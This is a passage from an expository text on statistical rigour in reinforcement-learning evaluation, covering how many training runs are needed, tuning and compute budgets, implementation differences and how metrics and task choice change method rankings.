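Fast simulators now make it possible to measure how quickly uncertainty shrinks as runs are added. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, where an agent collects reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a limit. Simulation and training both run on a GPU, and 500 million steps of PPO on a simple robot-arm task take 13 minutes. They trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks, for 1,280 runs in total.

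Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Runs beyond the fifth narrowed it slowly, and Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest navigation tasks and about 30% on the three hardest, where it was still about 30% with 20 runs because training occasionally failed altogether.

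Whether five runs are enough depends on the difference between the methods. Intervals based on Student's multiplier narrow steeply up to about five runs on almost any data, because the multiplier drops from 12.7 for two runs to 2.8 for five, so this narrowing doesn't show that five runs are enough. If two methods have similar means and both intervals have a half-width of 22%, the methods have to differ by about 31% before an interval for the difference excludes zero.

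On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who had stopped there would have seen no sign of a problem. Researchers who add runs only until the interval looks narrow enough take this risk, because they tend to stop when the runs agree by luck.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

The rule works poorly when scores fall into two groups. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the code of reinforcement-learning algorithms and keeps the versions that train best. One of its tasks is MountainCar, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain speed. A run that learns the task scores about −130, and a run that fails to learn it scores exactly −200.

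Three runs of the best DQN version tested gave a mean of −178.6, because two of them failed. Ten runs of the same program gave a mean of −144.9, and eight of them succeeded. The standard DQN failed in all ten of its runs, so the improvement is real (p < 0.001), but the first three runs made it look much smaller than it was.

If the true success rate is 80%, the mean of three runs can take only a few values:

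| Failures in three runs | Probability | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

None of these is close to the long-run average of −145. About half of all three-run experiments would show no failures, making the program look completely reliable. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even with the ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 44% to 97%.

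For such tasks, comparing success rates makes more sense than comparing means. A single outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), so by the rule, telling an 80% success rate from a 50% one takes about 36 runs per method.

Li and colleagues used ten runs on MountainCar and three on each of their other 25 comparisons. On pick-place, a MetaWorld task, the mean return rose from 6.8 to 964.7, a factor of 141, but the three runs in the higher mean scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. If both methods were equally likely to succeed, a single success in six runs, three per method, would come from the new program half the time. Li and colleagues advise reading this result as a solution that sometimes trains. Giving one task extra runs because its first result was disappointing can also bias a table, since the extra runs can correct unlucky scores but lucky scores on other tasks go unchecked.

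### Separating training, test maps and evaluation

Adding training runs is the right fix only if most of the variation in scores comes from training. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measures the sources of variation separately on a task from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of the map and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The study compares an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, with a feedforward network, which has no memory. Both were trained with the same 30 seeds. Each trained agent then played the same 64 test maps several times with its weights fixed, so only the random choice of actions changed between repeats of a map.

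The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and the feedforward network on 58.9%. For the difference between two runs that share a seed, with $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ evaluations per map, the variance is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_m n_r}.$$

The first term measures real differences between training runs. The second arises because different runs find different maps hard, and the third is the luck of a single evaluation. The number of pairs needed for 80% power is

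$$N = \frac{2.80^2\, V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, V}{\delta^2}.$$

If the two runs in a pair are independent, V is 2σ² and this becomes the earlier rule.

With one evaluation per run, detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points takes 3 pairs of runs, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. Randomness in evaluation accounts for a quarter of the variance, so playing each map three times only reduces the 43 pairs to 36. The extra evaluations are still worthwhile, because re-evaluating a run took about a minute and training an LSTM took more than six.

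Sharing seeds between the two methods hardly reduced the variance of the difference between them. The success rates of the two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across runs. If the runs in a pair were unrelated, their difference would have a variance of 143 squared percentage points. The figure of 43 pairs implies a slightly lower variance, about 135. Seeds that gave one network a high success rate were not noticeably better for the other, even though training on this machine was exactly repeatable.

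The results are very different when the same runs are summarized as yes or no. Reveron-Fonseca counts the task as acquired once an agent reaches at least 75% success at two consecutive checks during training. Evaluation luck accounts for 76% of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task takes 93 pairs with one evaluation and 46 with three, so extra evaluations can replace about half of the training runs.

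The 64 test maps are themselves a sample, which also limits how precisely the results apply to new maps. Even with unlimited training runs, the feedforward network's estimated success rate on new maps would have a margin of error of more than 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take at least 140 maps. Any benchmark that tests agents on a sample of generated levels has the same kind of limit.

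Extra runs also can't show why one method beats another. Thirty runs showed convincingly that the LSTM was better than the feedforward network, but it was also about four times larger and could count the steps it had taken, which matters when time is limited. In a second set of experiments, enlarging the feedforward network to the LSTM's size added 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.8. Giving the enlarged network the current step as an input added another 26.6 points and brought it within about 3 points of the LSTM. Most of the LSTM's lead therefore came from tracking the current step, rather than from its size or its memory of past observations.

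### Training language models

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is often too expensive to repeat 16 times, and reported gains are small. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points over the strongest earlier method on each of three vision-language models. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) trains a research agent and reports a gain of 3.0 points over GRPO, a standard algorithm for language models, with the same amount of computation. By the sample-size rule, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 4 runs per method if the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, 16 if it is 2 points, and 63 if it is 4.

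Evidence on the actual standard deviation is limited and mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code under three rules for selecting training test cases, with three runs per rule. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. In the larger model, two of the rules ended at 61.7% and 61.6%, a difference too small to confirm with any practical number of runs. The rules differed much more in whether failed programs gave wrong answers or exceeded resource limits, and three runs were informative about that difference.

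*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings. Accuracy differed more between these runs than it did after any change to the data or training recipe in the study. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the outcome it measures as well as on the model.

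A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If scores are normal, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. An estimate of 0.5 points is therefore compatible with a true value of 3. Researchers can narrow the interval by pooling the estimates from several settings, if they assume that scores vary equally in each. With three settings of three runs each, the interval extends from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate.

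Evaluation also adds noise, because language models usually sample their answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in Pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly at the first attempt. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, more than the typical gain from a new method. The upper figure of 15 points seems too high for a standard deviation, since 30 independent answers can't produce one above 9.1 points. It may be the range between evaluations.

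Averaging 20 evaluations of one model cuts the evaluation noise by a factor of about 4.5 without further training, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

Fitting a curve to a run's scores is another partial substitute for repeated training. The researcher evaluates the model at many points during a run and fits a function of the computation C used so far, for example

$$s(C) = s_0 + \frac{A - s_0}{1 + (C_{1/2}/C)^B}.$$

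Here $s_0$ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, $C_{1/2}$ is the amount of computation at which the score is halfway from $s_0$ to A, and B sets how steeply it rises. The curve uses all the evaluations, so the noise in any single one matters less. It also shows whether a method learns faster or reaches a higher ceiling, which a single final score can't show. But if training stops before the scores level off, very different ceilings can fit the data almost equally well.

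Fitting a curve to one run's checkpoints can't remove the luck of that run, which affects all of them together. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. One checkpoint's score then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A curve through 20 checkpoints can reduce this to about 1.2, but adding more checkpoints can't bring it below 1.

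A researcher who can repeat only one method can fit a curve to each of its runs and use the spread of the fitted ceilings to judge methods trained once. This assumes that all the methods vary equally between runs. With a single run per method, the sample-size rule gives 80% power only for differences of about four standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the smallest reliably detectable gain is therefore about 4 points, even without any evaluation noise. That is larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points reported in papers such as Xiao and colleagues'.

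## Equal budgets, tuning and implementations

More runs reduce the influence of chance, but they can't correct for one method having more computation, more tuning or better code than the other. Anyone comparing a larger network with a changed algorithm has to decide what to hold equal, and the options conflict.

### Six ways to set an equal budget

Most studies give every method the same number of environment steps. This suits problems where experience is scarce, such as training on a real robot. Counting episodes instead can mislead, because episodes differ in length. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another reaches the goal after 100. By the second episode, the first agent may look like the faster learner, though it has had about a hundred times as much data.

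Two methods with equal steps can still differ in gradient updates, parameters, arithmetic, wall-clock time and memory. The arithmetic depends on the first two and on the batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that each update learns from. In a network of dense layers, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per recorded step, and computing the gradients costs about twice as much again. The arithmetic per environment step is therefore roughly proportional to

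$$P \times B \times R,$$

where P is the number of parameters, B the batch size and R the replay ratio. (Convolutional layers use each parameter at many positions in an image, so their parameter count understates the arithmetic.) Even at the same network size, equal updates need not mean equal arithmetic. BRO uses batches of 128 and SAC batches of 256, so each SAC update processes twice as many recorded steps.

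Many agents keep a second, slowly changing copy of the critic, which doubles the memory needed for the critic's parameters, and the replay buffer can take up far more memory. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) could train eight PPO agents at once on their GPU servers but only two DQN agents, because on Atari DQN stores about a million states and PPO stores about a thousand.

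### Arithmetic and wall-clock time

The two budget measures that conflict most sharply are arithmetic and wall-clock time. Nauman and colleagues trained BRO with five critic sizes, from 0.55 to 26.31 million parameters, at five replay ratios from 1 to 15. They report that the largest critic at ratio 1 needs a third of the wall-clock time of "a small model" at ratio 15. They don't give the small model's size there, but the figure fits the timings in their appendix if they mean the smallest critic. In the same appendix, the largest critic at ratio 5 takes about as long as the smallest at ratio 15.

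| Critic parameters | Replay ratio | Arithmetic, relative to first row | Wall-clock time, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 million | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 26.31 million | 1 | 3.2 | about 1/3 |
| 26.31 million | 5 | 16 | about 1 |

The large critic at ratio 1 does about three times the arithmetic in a third of the time. Updates have to run in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, and a small network leaves most of the GPU's parallel capacity idle. Extra layers save less time than extra width because each layer needs the previous layer's output.

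Both timings fit a simple model in which each environment step takes a fixed time for the simulator and other overheads, plus some time for each update. Under this model, the overheads take as long as three updates of the smallest critic. The model also implies that an update of the largest critic takes only three times as long as an update of the smallest, although the largest has 48 times as many parameters and so needs 48 times the arithmetic.

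It is therefore impossible to equalise replay ratio, arithmetic and running time all at once. If the largest critic runs at a replay ratio of 1, the smallest needs a ratio of 48 to match its arithmetic, and by this model it would take 8.5 times as long. Ratios of 5 for the largest and 15 for the smallest match the time, but the largest then does 16 times the arithmetic. At equal replay ratios, the largest uses more arithmetic and more time.

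The timings also depend on how a laboratory uses its hardware. Nauman and colleagues ran each task separately on an A100 GPU, so any capacity that a small network left idle was wasted. A laboratory that trains many agents at once could fit several small ones on the same GPU, and the total time for its experiment would then be closer to proportional to the number of arithmetic operations.

If two architectures are too different to match, Patterson and colleagues suggest fixing the size of one and testing the other at several increasing sizes. A grid like BRO's goes further, because readers can look up the comparison under whichever budget limits them. But BRO's grid took 2,500 runs, with ten runs on each of ten tasks for each of the 25 combinations of size and replay ratio.

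### Tuning and the ranking of methods

The tuning budget is harder to equalise than computation, and papers often report little about it. Tuning had a large effect on Atari 100k results from the start. Kaiser and colleagues showed that SimPLe, their method that learns a model of the game, beat Rainbow. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the short training length and called the result DER, which beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, use this history to show how far a result can depend on tuning. Tuning can also change the amount of computation. Rainbow updates its network every four steps, but DER was retuned to update at every step, so it has four times the replay ratio.

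Obando-Ceron and colleagues then examined how well good hyperparameter settings carry over. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and DrQ(ε) on 26 Atari games, at 100,000 steps and at 40 million frames, with five runs per setting, for a total of about 108,000 runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values and measured how much the ranking changed when they changed the agent, the training length or the game. The best values for one agent were mostly good for the other. They mostly did not carry over from short to long training, and they carried over least between games. On Kangaroo and Gopher, for example, the rankings of batch sizes were nearly opposite. Some of this disagreement must be chance, since each game had only five runs per setting, but the ranking method partly allows for this by treating values with overlapping scores as tied.

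Researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then evaluate on the whole suite. A method whose best settings differ from game to game will do worse under that procedure than one with a good setting for all games. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of this dependence. If $z_m(h)$ is a method's average normalised score on task m with setting h, its sensitivity is

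$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_h z_m(h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m(h).$$

The first term is the score with the best setting for each task, and the second is the score with the best single setting for all tasks. An invented example with two tasks shows why the difference matters:

| | Setting 1 (task 1, task 2) | Setting 2 (task 1, task 2) | Tuned per task | Best single setting | Sensitivity |
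|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Method D | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

Method C ranks first if researchers tune for each task, and D ranks first if they use one setting throughout.

Adkins and colleagues found the same pattern in PPO. They compared the plain algorithm with six variants that rescale its inputs, value targets or *advantages*, which are estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Testing 625 settings of each algorithm on five simulated robots, with 200 runs per combination, took more than 4.3 million runs. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both the score with per-task tuning and the sensitivity. For the common method, which standardises advantages within each batch, the score rose by more than the sensitivity. For the other two, which divide by a range of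 recent returns, sensitivity rose by more than the score. The score with the best single setting is the per-task score minus the sensitivity, so by these estimates the last two variants score higher than plain PPO when each algorithm is tuned per task, but lower when each uses its best single setting.

New algorithms also tend to have more hyperparameters to tune. Adkins and colleagues count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. Part of an improvement credited to an algorithmic change may therefore come from the extra tuning it allows.

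### Tuning at scale

Omi and colleagues measured the effects of tuning in offline learning. Their JumpStart study covers ten algorithms and 114 datasets, half from Atari and half from continuous control. Some of the algorithms imitate recorded behaviour, while others also learn from the recorded rewards. The team ran all ten on continuous control and five on Atari. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried 200 settings and trained one policy with each. In total, they trained 162,864 policies and used nearly a million GPU-hours.

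They also ran several of the algorithms using the original authors' code, three times each, with the recommended settings or the published settings for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets in both sets of results, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL in these reference runs but below it after tuning, by both the IQM and the optimality gap. The tuned versions came from a different software library, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. On continuous control, tuning also moved plain imitation of the data from near the bottom of the ranking, where earlier studies often place it, to about the middle.

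Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm–dataset pairs, or 83% without outliers. Running each setting only once added chance variation to the spread between settings, and the wide search ranges, in which learning rates could differ by a factor of 1,000, increased it further. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A researcher who has tried only a few settings is therefore likely to learn more from trying others than from repeating the same ones, but this advantage disappears once the search has found settings that perform well.

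On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops when scores level off may therefore have good agents but an unreliable ranking. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising. The ranking probably settled early partly because only five algorithms ran on Atari and one of them, BCQ, was far behind the rest. Both results use the full search as the reference, so agreement with it is always perfect at the end, even if the final ranking is partly luck.

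Good defaults can replace part of the hyperparameter search. For six algorithms, Omi and colleagues set each hyperparameter to its median value among the best 10% of settings on other environments. On 25 held-out environments, these median settings reached an IQM of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the software library's defaults and 0.93 after full tuning. They achieved about half the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new environments.

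### From offline to online training

Some of these findings may not hold for online agents, which collect their own data. Both the settings and the seed affect which data these agents learn from, so seeds may account for more of the variation, and the 92% figure may be too high. The budget of 25 to 50 settings is also uncertain, because online agents have additional hyperparameters for exploration. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that constantly changing data and learning targets may be one reason the best settings depend on training length.

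The JumpStart results can't show whether extra computation should go into a larger network or a higher replay ratio, because they come from offline training, which has no environment steps to define a replay ratio. But tuning can also reverse a ranking in online training, as both DER's win over SimPLe and the PPO results show.

### The best of ten equal settings

Tuning also makes a method look better than it is, for the same reason that reporting the best checkpoint does. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that are all equally good, runs each one five times and reports the highest average. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a standard deviation of σ/√5, or 0.45σ. The highest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their common mean, so the reported score is too high by

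$$\frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.69\,\sigma.$$

The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs:

| Equally good settings | Bias with one run each | Bias with five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.69σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 1.01σ |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 1.23σ |

If a new method is tried at ten settings and a baseline at only one, with five runs per setting, comparing the new method's best average with the baseline's favors the new method. Even if all the settings are equally good, the new method will come out ahead ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven averages is equally likely to be the highest.

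Adding tasks makes this worse when the researcher chooses a setting for each task separately. On 26 equally noisy games, the average bias stays at 0.69σ while the standard error of the average difference between two methods falls to 0.12σ, so two identical methods would appear to differ by more than five standard errors. If the researcher chooses one setting for the whole suite, luck partly averages out across games before the choice, and the bias drops to about 0.13σ. With SUNRISE's eight settings per game and three runs per setting, the bias would be 0.82σ if the settings were equally good.

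The standard remedy is to run the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only those runs. Their average is an unbiased estimate of that setting's performance. Patterson and colleagues consider this much better than reporting the tuning runs, but they point out that it discards the runs from the first stage and that its confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the choice of setting. For example, with ten runs per setting in the search and 100 afterwards, a researcher may choose a second-best setting and then estimate its performance very precisely.

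They propose a bootstrap that reuses the search runs. It redraws each setting's runs with replacement, records the highest average across settings, and repeats this many times. This shows how much the outcome of tuning varies, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the mean of the recorded values is at least as high as the original maximum, which was already too high. Choosing the setting from the redrawn runs and scoring it on the runs left out would avoid this. With ten runs per setting, each redraw leaves out about a third of them.

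Omi and colleagues reduce the bias by averaging the best quarter of settings instead of taking the single best. If all the settings were equally good, this average would still be about 1.3σ too high, so their check with new runs is important. They took the setting at the 95th percentile of each search and trained it with five new seeds. The aggregate scores from these runs were nearly identical to the averages of the best quarter. A setting at the 95th percentile should do somewhat better than that average, so the match suggests the best settings are almost equally good or part of the chosen setting's original score was luck.

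### Sharing out the tuning effort

Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to try at least the same number of settings for every method. If researchers test six values of one algorithm's only hyperparameter, they could test three values of the first hyperparameter and two of the second for an algorithm that has two. Both algorithms get six settings, but the second search is coarser. Equal numbers of settings also require unequal computation when one network is larger. At the same replay ratio and batch size, a trial of BRO's largest critic takes 48 times as much arithmetic as a trial of its smallest.

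Using identical hyperparameters for both networks also tends to favor the smaller one, since the settings usually come from work on it. A study that skips retuning can therefore underestimate a larger network's performance. The lack of retuning may explain why Henderson and colleagues' larger PPO network collapsed.

Researchers also know their own method best. Nauman and colleagues used more than 15,000 training runs to arrive at BRO's design, and the ten tasks they used to test its components are among the 40 in their main comparison. They reported tuned versions of SAC and TD3 with two updates per step instead of one, but they did not search as extensively for either baseline. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Patterson and colleagues found that DQN performed much worse than a simple alternative when it used default settings from another environment, but improved greatly after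 retuning. They recommend accepting the risk of slightly favoring the baseline, and testing it on tasks where its creators reported good results, since they had good reason to tune it well.

### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Copying a published score avoids having to run the baseline, and the score may reflect careful tuning by people who knew the method. Nauman and colleagues copied scores for TD-MPC2, a competing agent, but ran the other baselines themselves. A copied score is comparable only if the task version, reference scores, evaluation protocol and training length all match. Omi and colleagues note that offline RL researchers have sometimes copied results between versions of the same environment, and advise against copying unless all these details match.

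A copied score can also reflect an outdated implementation choice. Castro cites work in which DQN improved significantly after researchers replaced its original optimiser, RMSProp, with Adam. A new method that uses Adam will look better than DQN did in its original results, even if the method's main idea adds nothing.

### Implementations of the same algorithm

Researchers who run the baseline themselves usually take it from a software library, and libraries differ in more than their default settings. Hundal and colleagues trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, five times per game, with the same hyperparameters. With three of them (Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL), half of the runs scored above human level. With RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did, which Hundal and colleagues attribute to serious bugs. A researcher who used either of these two as a baseline could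 easily mistake the effect of a bug in it for an improvement in the new method.

The three better implementations were about equal over the whole suite, but they differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three significant results would appear by chance. Only Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

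Hundal and colleagues traced some of the differences to episode length. Baselines let episodes run beyond 108,000 frames (30 minutes of play), where the other two implementations stopped. With the same limit, its mean score on Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 850,000, close to the others, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared. Two other inconsistencies in the code, both in how gradients are processed, did not explain the remaining differences. On Chopper Command, Baselines still scored about 900 while the others scored more than 5,500, and the cause remains unknown. The original implementation was thus the one that differed from the other two, so using an algorithm's original code does not guarantee a standard result.

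Hundal and colleagues examined papers from 2017 to 2024, mostly from two large conferences in 2023, and found 23 that treated implementations as interchangeable. They used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from one of these papers, which had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah. The recommended batch size was again the best. The recommended network, with layers of 400 and 300 units, no longer beat one with two layers of 100, and the recommended reward scale no longer beat the alternatives. Hundal and colleagues describe the last two conclusions as flipped. That is too strong, because five runs on a single task could easily fail to detect a real difference, but the larger network's advantage may have depended on the code.

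The safest comparison uses one codebase in which the baseline is the new method with a single change switched off. A bug in the shared code can still affect one version more than the other, so the baseline's scores should match reliable published results under the same conditions.

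## How rankings change with the metric and the choice of tasks

Even when two methods have equal budgets, equal tuning and shared code, their ranking can depend on the summary statistic used and the tasks in the suite. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recomputed published results on three benchmarks, using several summary statistics and confidence intervals. Newer agents have since overtaken the ones they compared, but rankings can reverse in the same way on any suite with uneven scores.

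### The 2021 reanalyses

On the full-length Atari benchmark, the order of eight agents differed between the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. The comparison used 55 games with sticky actions, mostly with five runs per game. The mean was especially misleading for DreamerV2 and M-IQN (a variant of IQN), which both had human-normalized scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds 0.9 to the mean, as much as human-level play on 50 other games. The James Bond scores hardly affect the other three measures.

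Performance profiles explain the other reversals. IQN's profile lay above Rainbow's for scores of 2 or more, but below it for lower scores. The optimality gap measures only the part of the profile below 1, so Rainbow does better on it. The mean also includes IQN's whole lead at high scores, while the IQM leaves out the part of that lead in the top quarter of runs. The median depends only on the game with the 28th-highest mean score, so it can rank two algorithms differently from the IQM when their profiles cross near the middle.

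Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar trade-off among the newer agents in general. These agents typically improved on average relative to humans, which raises the median or the IQM, but they seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level, which increases the optimality gap.

Some published rankings had little support once confidence intervals were added. M-IQN's creators had claimed a higher median than Rainbow's, but their intervals overlapped heavily, and M-IQN had only three runs per game. Researchers had considered C51, which learns a distribution of returns instead of their average, much better than DQN, but C51's interval and profile overlapped substantially with those of a DQN trained with the Adam optimiser.

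On the DeepMind Control Suite, the reanalysis covered nine methods on six tasks. Nearly all of them had been reported as an improvement over at least one of the others, typically because of higher mean scores on individual tasks. In the reanalysis, most did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat, and most confidence intervals for the overall mean overlapped. The gaps between methods were small compared with the differences between runs of the same method. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported gains were spurious. Overlapping intervals alone can't establish that, but the runs did not support the reported order.

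Several claims that one method beats another on Procgen had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70%, based on ten runs on each of 16 games. The probability of improvement of UCB-DrAC, which alters the agent's input images, over PLR, which selects the levels to train on, was only 40 to 50%.

It is easy to misread these percentages as the chance that the claim is true. They are the chance that one run beats another, and a modest value is compatible with a real and consistent gain. If a method is better by half a standard deviation on every game and scores are normal, it wins a pair of runs with probability

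$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64.$$

Ten runs on each of 16 games would be enough to confirm such a gain. A method that always wins on ten of the games and always loses on the other six has almost the same probability of improvement, 0.63, but its game-by-game results are very different, and only the first method is a safe replacement for the old one.

### Mean against median on Atari 100k

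The mean and the median can also disagree about which agent is best when training is short. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained seven older agents on Atari 100k. One uses the dueling architecture from 2016, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Another is Double DQN, which reduces overestimated action values. Four of the seven scored as follows:

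| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The dueling agent's median is more than twice that of any other agent, but Double DQN and C51 have higher means. Double DQN's lead in the mean is 0.025, or 0.64 summed over the 26 games, and a better result on a single game could account for that. Based on the reported errors, this lead is only about 1.2 standard errors, while the dueling agent's lead in the median is far too large to be chance variation between runs.

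The ranking of agents also depends on training length. At 200 million frames, the leading agents learned distributions of returns, so researchers working on Atari 100k compared their methods with such agents, including DER. Korkmaz argues that they overlooked a stronger baseline, the dueling agent. DrQ, which adds image augmentation to a dueling agent, had a reported gain of 82% over DER. The dueling agent alone came within 11% of DrQ's published score, and it scored 15% higher than DrQ in a rerun by Agarwal and colleagues.

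Tuning may explain part of this result. Korkmaz used the DrQ paper's hyperparameters for all the baselines, and those settings suited a method built on the dueling architecture. C51 and IQN might have done better with settings tuned for them.

### Different tasks, different winners

Researchers who can't run the full Atari suite choose different subsets of its games. The first DQN paper used seven games, and the paper on A3C, a later agent, used five of those seven. According to Korkmaz, even the 26 games of Atari 100k are a biased selection, because the benchmark's creators chose games on which Rainbow or their own method, SimPLe, did well.

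Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several sets of games, with five runs per game, and computed each agent's IQM with a stratified bootstrap interval. The ranking of the two agents changed with the set of games, but a few chosen sets can't show how often an ordinary choice of games would reverse it.

In their JumpStart study of offline learning, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes from 57 continuous-control datasets and ranked ten algorithms on each subset. They then counted how often the algorithm that led on the full set was replaced by another that ranked first by both the IQM and the optimality gap.

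| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was still about 10%. These are ordinary sizes for an evaluation. The paper that introduced the Decision Transformer (DT), which conditions its actions on a desired return, used 12 continuous-control datasets. Omi and colleagues also searched their random subsets for favourable ones and found some with 10 to 12 datasets that put ACT, DT or BCQ clearly first by both measures. A researcher could therefore make any of the three look best with a benchmark of ordinary size.

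The percentages probably understate the disagreement between separate benchmarks. Each subset is compared with the full suite that contains it, so the disagreement must fall to zero when the subset includes all 57 datasets, even if a different 57 datasets would have a different winner.

The scores on each collection of datasets show why the winner changes. ACT leads on the full suite, but BCQ does better in PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze:

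| Collection | Datasets | ACT's IQM | BCQ's IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (mostly simulated walking and balancing) | 28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | 2.13 | 0.16 |

Almost half of the datasets come from MuJoCo, where the two algorithms score nearly the same, so their ranking depends largely on the smaller collections. A random subset of 10 datasets has a 30% chance of including none from AntMaze, where ACT has a large lead. For a subset of 20, the chance is 6%.

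### Kendall's tau and the source of the data

Counting winners ignores changes further down the ranking. *Kendall's tau* compares two complete rankings by checking every pair of methods. If the two rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then for n methods

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings have a Kendall's tau (τ) of 1, opposite rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five of six pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A ranking of ten algorithms has 45 pairs.

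Omi and colleagues used tau to test whether rankings carry over between datasets from different sources. They divided the 57 datasets into five groups by the source of the behaviour: humans (7 datasets), agents trained by reinforcement learning (32), scripted controllers (8), policies trained to imitate (4), and a mixture of planners and trained agents (6). They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings for every pair of groups. The average tau was 0.17 for rankings by the IQM and 0.16 for rankings by the optimality gap. Without ties, a tau of 0.17 means that two rankings agree on about 26 of the 45 pairs of algorithms, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 22 or 23.

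Chance variation between training runs affected the rankings much less. When Omi and colleagues recomputed the continuous-control ranking using runs with new seeds, the tau between the new and original rankings was 0.94 by the IQM and 0.83 by the optimality gap.

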